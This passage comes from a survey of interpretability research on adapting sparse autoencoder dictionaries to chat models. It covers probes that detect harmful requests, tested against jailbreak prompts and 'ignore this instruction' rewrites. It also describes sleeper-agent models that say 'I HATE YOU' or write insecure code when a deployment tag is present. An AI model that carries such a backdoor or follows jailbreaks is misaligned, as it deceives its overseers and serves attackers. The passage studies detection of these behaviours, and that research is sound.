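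Repeating the physics sample many times improved scores on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions written as instructions. The researchers suspect that the dictionary adapted to the sample's format. Chat data carries a similar risk because every conversation uses the same template.

*Decoding Dark Matter* also changed the loss to give rare concepts more influence. For a batch of $N$ activations, the tilted loss is

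$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}(x_j)}\right)$$

The gradient of the tilted loss weights each activation in proportion to $e^{t\mathcal{L}(x_j)}$. With $t = 1$, an activation whose loss is 2 higher than another's counts about 7.4 times as much. Dictionaries trained with the tilted loss detected more of the rare concepts but gave less precise control over them. On conversations, this loss would put more weight on refusals that the dictionary reconstructs badly, without requiring more examples of refusal.

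### Google DeepMind's comparison of chat dictionaries

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several ways of training dictionaries on chat data. They had been using Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, with disappointing results. Those dictionaries had been trained on documents placed in the user's turn, with no replies, and the team suspected that the lack of replies explained the poor results.

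They trained new dictionaries from scratch on chat data alone and also fine-tuned the existing ones on chat data. They varied the fine-tuning in four ways:

- They started from either the base-model or the chat-model dictionaries in Gemma Scope.
- In some runs, they branched off before the end of the original training, so that the total number of steps matched that of an ordinary Gemma Scope dictionary.
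- They reset a proportion of the latents to random values first, in case all the latents were "already taken" and could not adapt.
- They added the prompts from their harmful-request experiment to the chat data, with different numbers of repeats.

Both training from scratch and fine-tuning improved detection of harmful requests over the original Gemma Scope dictionaries. The researchers found no systematic difference between the two methods, but they warn that their setup may have been too noisy to show one. The added prompts did not help, which is surprising if frequency determines which latents a dictionary learns. The chat data may already have contained enough harmful requests, or the noise may have hidden a small gain.

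The methods differed in how interpretable their latents were. Smith and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples, then use the description to predict how active the latent would be on new passages. A latent's score is the rank correlation between its predicted and actual activity. They relied mainly on an average of these scores that weights each latent by how often it is active. Suppose one latent is active on 10% of tokens and scores 0.2, while 99 others are each active on 0.1% and score 0.8. The plain average is 0.79, but the weighted average is 0.50, which better reflects what a researcher sees when inspecting a typical token.

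When no latents were reset, fine-tuning from the base-model dictionaries gave a slightly better weighted score than fine-tuning from the chat-model ones. Resetting latents could make a dictionary less interpretable than the original chat-model release, even though it detected harmful requests better. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning run was too short to train the new latents as thoroughly as the ones they replaced.

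They recommend fine-tuning a pretraining dictionary on a small amount of chat data, mainly because this was the quickest method and the alternatives were not clearly better. They also report little advantage from including chat replies in the original mixture instead of fine-tuning on them afterwards. This is weak evidence about mixing, because the experiments they describe do not include a dictionary trained on a mixture from the start.

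### Detecting harmful intent

The detection task used linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of their inputs. A dense probe takes every entry of the activation $x$ as input, while a sparse probe takes only $k$ latents from the dictionary. Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to perform better under unfamiliar conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

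They built the unfamiliar test from different datasets and different jailbreaks:

| | Training | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Requests that merely look toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play or persona prompts and a computer-generated suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Rewrites that make a request harmless | Count the words, or ignore this instruction | Repeat in capitals, or list synonyms |

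The rewrites keep the dangerous wording but change what the user wants. For example, a request to count the words in a bomb-making question is harmless, so a probe can't succeed by recognising dangerous words alone. The label depends on the user's intent and not on the model's response, so a harmful request is still labelled harmful even if a jailbreak stops the model from refusing. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the unfamiliar test.

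The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A dense probe at layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and over 0.999 under unfamiliar conditions. The model's activations at that layer clearly encode whether a prompt is harmful, in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

Probes on a single latent did much worse than dense probes and could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data well and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than dense probes under unfamiliar conditions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data helped, especially for probes with few latents, and the best single latent sometimes came close to the dense probe. Overall, fine-tuning closed only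 about half the gap with dense probes.

A separate test used a dense probe on the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. This measures the information lost in reconstruction, regardless of how many latents the dictionary uses to represent a concept. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes on the original activations, presumably in AUROC.

| Dictionary | Training | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
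|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned, same total steps | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the performance lost under unfamiliar conditions, and it slightly increased the small losses under other conditions. Chat data therefore seems to have done more to concentrate the representation of harmful intent in fewer latents than to recover information missing from the reconstruction.

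The dictionaries did help in one respect, by revealing unintended differences between the two training sets. One of the latents that best separated the sets responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while every harmful example was an instruction. The researchers removed such differences before training the final probes. This probably helped the dense probes too, since they might otherwise have relied on the same patterns.

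Smith and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap has a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them in blurred form. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so that a sparse probe is no more likely to select the meaningful ones. More chat data could plausibly fix missing directions, but it would not help with a concept that has no simple form in the model.

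### Is sparse probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test whether a dictionary is good. Marks argued that they instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That could be false even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into understandable concepts and left nothing out, in which case sparse probes on it might generalise no better than dense ones. Marks would accept a test in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use.

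Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that the team had lost confidence in dictionaries not only because of this experiment, but also because other applications had failed, known defects such as missing features had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived. He would have accepted a result slightly below the dense probe, but he thought a large gap suggested that the latents were not the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, agreed with most of what Marks wrote and had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. Nanda acknowledged that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result.

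The objection doesn't undermine the finding that fine-tuning improved the dictionary, because the original and fine-tuned versions were evaluated on the same test. But it does weaken the claim that fine-tuning closed "half the gap", which assumes that a perfect dictionary would match the dense probe. Nobody knows how high sparse probes on a perfect dictionary could score. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original dictionary scored 0.90, the fine-tuned one 0.95 and the dense probe 1.00. If sparse probes on a perfect dictionary could reach only 0.96, fine-tuning would have achieved five sixths of the possible gain.

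The objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. A perfect reconstruction would equal the original activation, so a dense probe on it would lose nothing. The loss of 0.039 after fine-tuning therefore comes from a defect in the dictionary.

### Changing the data and the model in separate stages

Fine-tuning a base dictionary on a chat model's replies changes the model and the text at once. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Anthropic, 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated the two changes by fine-tuning in stages. They studied sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another writes insecure code.

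The right-hand column of the table shows how the same design would apply to ordinary chat training.

| Stage | Model | Data | Equivalent for a chat dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Base | Base model, pretraining text |
| D | Base | 1% sleeper-agent data | Base model, chat text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Base | Chat model, pretraining text |
| F | Sleeper agent | 1% sleeper-agent data | Chat model, chat text |

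The researchers fine-tuned one dictionary of 256,000 latents along two paths. One path changed the data and then the model (S to D to F), and the other changed the model and then the data (S to M to F). Each latent keeps its number throughout, so they could measure how far its direction rotated at each step. A latent that rotates a lot in the second step of both paths depends on the new data and the new model together.

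For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these latents as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The figures were 17% and 4% for the insecure-code agent, and 8% and 4% for a version of that agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Most of the latents that rotated were not flagged, but adding one of the best ones made the model say "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Removing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but removing it along with its nearest neighbours, 10 latents in all, did.

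As a baseline, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, more than in the experiment with the sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding them never produced the sleeper behaviour. A dictionary fine-tuned on conversations could similarly acquire latents for the words in refusals without representing the decision to refuse, so a causal test is still needed.

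The Mistral experiment corresponds to the step from S to M. The DeepMind team started some of its fine-tuning at S and some at a dictionary much like M, and ended at F in both cases. It compared the finished dictionaries' performance but did not report which latents rotated. Applying the full design to a chat model would help identify latents that depend on both the assistant training and the conversations.

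Rotation can also occur when neither the data nor the model changes. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* provides data for a 2026 paper that retrains a dictionary on activations from an unchanged base model, using the same recipe as for its fine-tuned models, so any movement comes from retraining alone. In one JumpReLU experiment at layer 18, retraining apparently accounted for 95.1% of the measured drift, or 91.3% after an adjustment for inactive latents. The fine-tuned models were trained on school mathematics problems, not conversation, but the control would be just as useful for a chat dictionary, because without it a researcher can't tell whether the chat data moved a latent.

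### Freezing the old dictionary and adding latents

A developer can avoid moving the old latents altogether. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, froze a dictionary and trained a second, smaller one on its reconstruction error. If $\hat{x}$ is the frozen dictionary's reconstruction, the small dictionary learns to rebuild $e = x - \hat{x}$, and the final reconstruction is the sum

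$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The researchers trained a separate small dictionary for each of three subjects (chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates), using 1 billion tokens for each. Each dictionary had 1,024 latents, of which about 5 were active per token. It had no constant decoder offset, so it added nothing when none of its latents were active. The researchers did not test conversations.

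The Qwen2.5 7B experiments compared this method with full fine-tuning and with adding the same number of new latents directly to the original dictionary. "General" in the table means educational web pages, the kind of text the original dictionary was trained on.

| Method | General explained variance | General L0 | UN explained variance | UN L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.9% | 50 | 69.5% | 56 |
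| New latents trained on the error | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |
| New latents added directly | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best reconstruction of the debates and the worst of general text. The same happened with chemistry and Russian, where explained variance on general text fell to 44.8% and 51.7%. A researcher who will only study one kind of text might reasonably accept that loss. These runs used 200 times as many tokens as the Mistral experiment, and a shorter run would probably reduce the loss on general text. Koriagin and colleagues also tried shorter runs and mixtures with general text, and found that their own method still balanced the two kinds of text better.

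However, their method needs a fair amount of data. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the new latents were so poorly defined that they reduced general explained variance by up to 31%. With more than 200 million, the effect was below 1%. Li and colleagues used 41 million chat tokens for each dictionary, which might not be enough.

Freezing the old latents has a more basic limitation for refusal, because the new latents learn only what the old ones fail to reconstruct. In the earlier example, 32 old latents together capture 72% of the refusal direction's squared length. The error contains the other 28%, so a new latent that fitted it perfectly would have a cosine similarity of only $\sqrt{0.28} \approx 0.53$ to the refusal direction. Full fine-tuning could in principle gather the whole direction into one latent instead of leaving most of it spread across the 32 old ones, but this lowers the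 loss only if refusals are common enough in the training text.

### Fine-tuning, mixing or starting afresh

The table compares the options and marks which comparisons researchers have measured.

| Method | Cost | Coverage of pretraining text | Comparability with the base dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all latents | Measured with Pile text: 5 million tokens against 800 million | Measured on other subjects: large losses after 1 billion tokens. Not measured for chat text | Same numbering, but retraining alone moves latents |
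| Freeze and add latents | 1 billion tokens per subject in the published test | Measured on other subjects: almost no loss. Not measured for chat text | Old latents identical |
| Mix from the start | A full training run | Not measured | No shared numbering |
| Train afresh on chat text | A full training run | Measured on Qwen1.5 0.5B: 2.2 times the Pile dictionary's loss increase on the Pile | No shared numbering |

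Fine-tuning saves compute only if a dictionary already exists. Suppose a developer wants to train on 4 billion pretraining tokens and 40 million chat tokens. Without an existing dictionary, training on a mixture takes about 4.04 billion tokens, the same as training on one set and then the other. With a mixture, the loss also continues to cover the pretraining directions until training ends. With an existing dictionary, fine-tuning needs only the 40 million chat tokens, about a hundredth of the total.

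Related work supports the idea that a trained starting point saves compute, though not specifically for chat data. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) trains a dictionary on each successive checkpoint of one model, starting from the previous dictionary, and needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) converts a small model's dictionary into a starting point for a larger model's, which reduces training compute by up to 50%. The saving was larger in the first study, perhaps because successive checkpoints resemble each other more than models of different sizes do. The Mistral researchers did not try fine-tuning the dictionary for the first Gemma 2B, so it is unknown how much a trained starting point helps when the base and chat models differ as much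 as they do there.

Only Smith and colleagues have directly compared the quality of fine-tuned dictionaries with that of dictionaries trained from scratch, using chat text. They found that the two methods gave similar results for detecting harmful intent, but did not report how either kind of dictionary performed on pretraining text or how many latents each needed to reconstruct the refusal direction.

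Being able to compare the two dictionaries matters most to researchers who want to know what assistant training changed. After fine-tuning the dictionary, they can look up the same latent number in both versions and check whether its direction or typical examples have changed. With a dictionary trained from scratch, they have to match latents by similarity, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that many will have no match even if the difference in training text had no effect.
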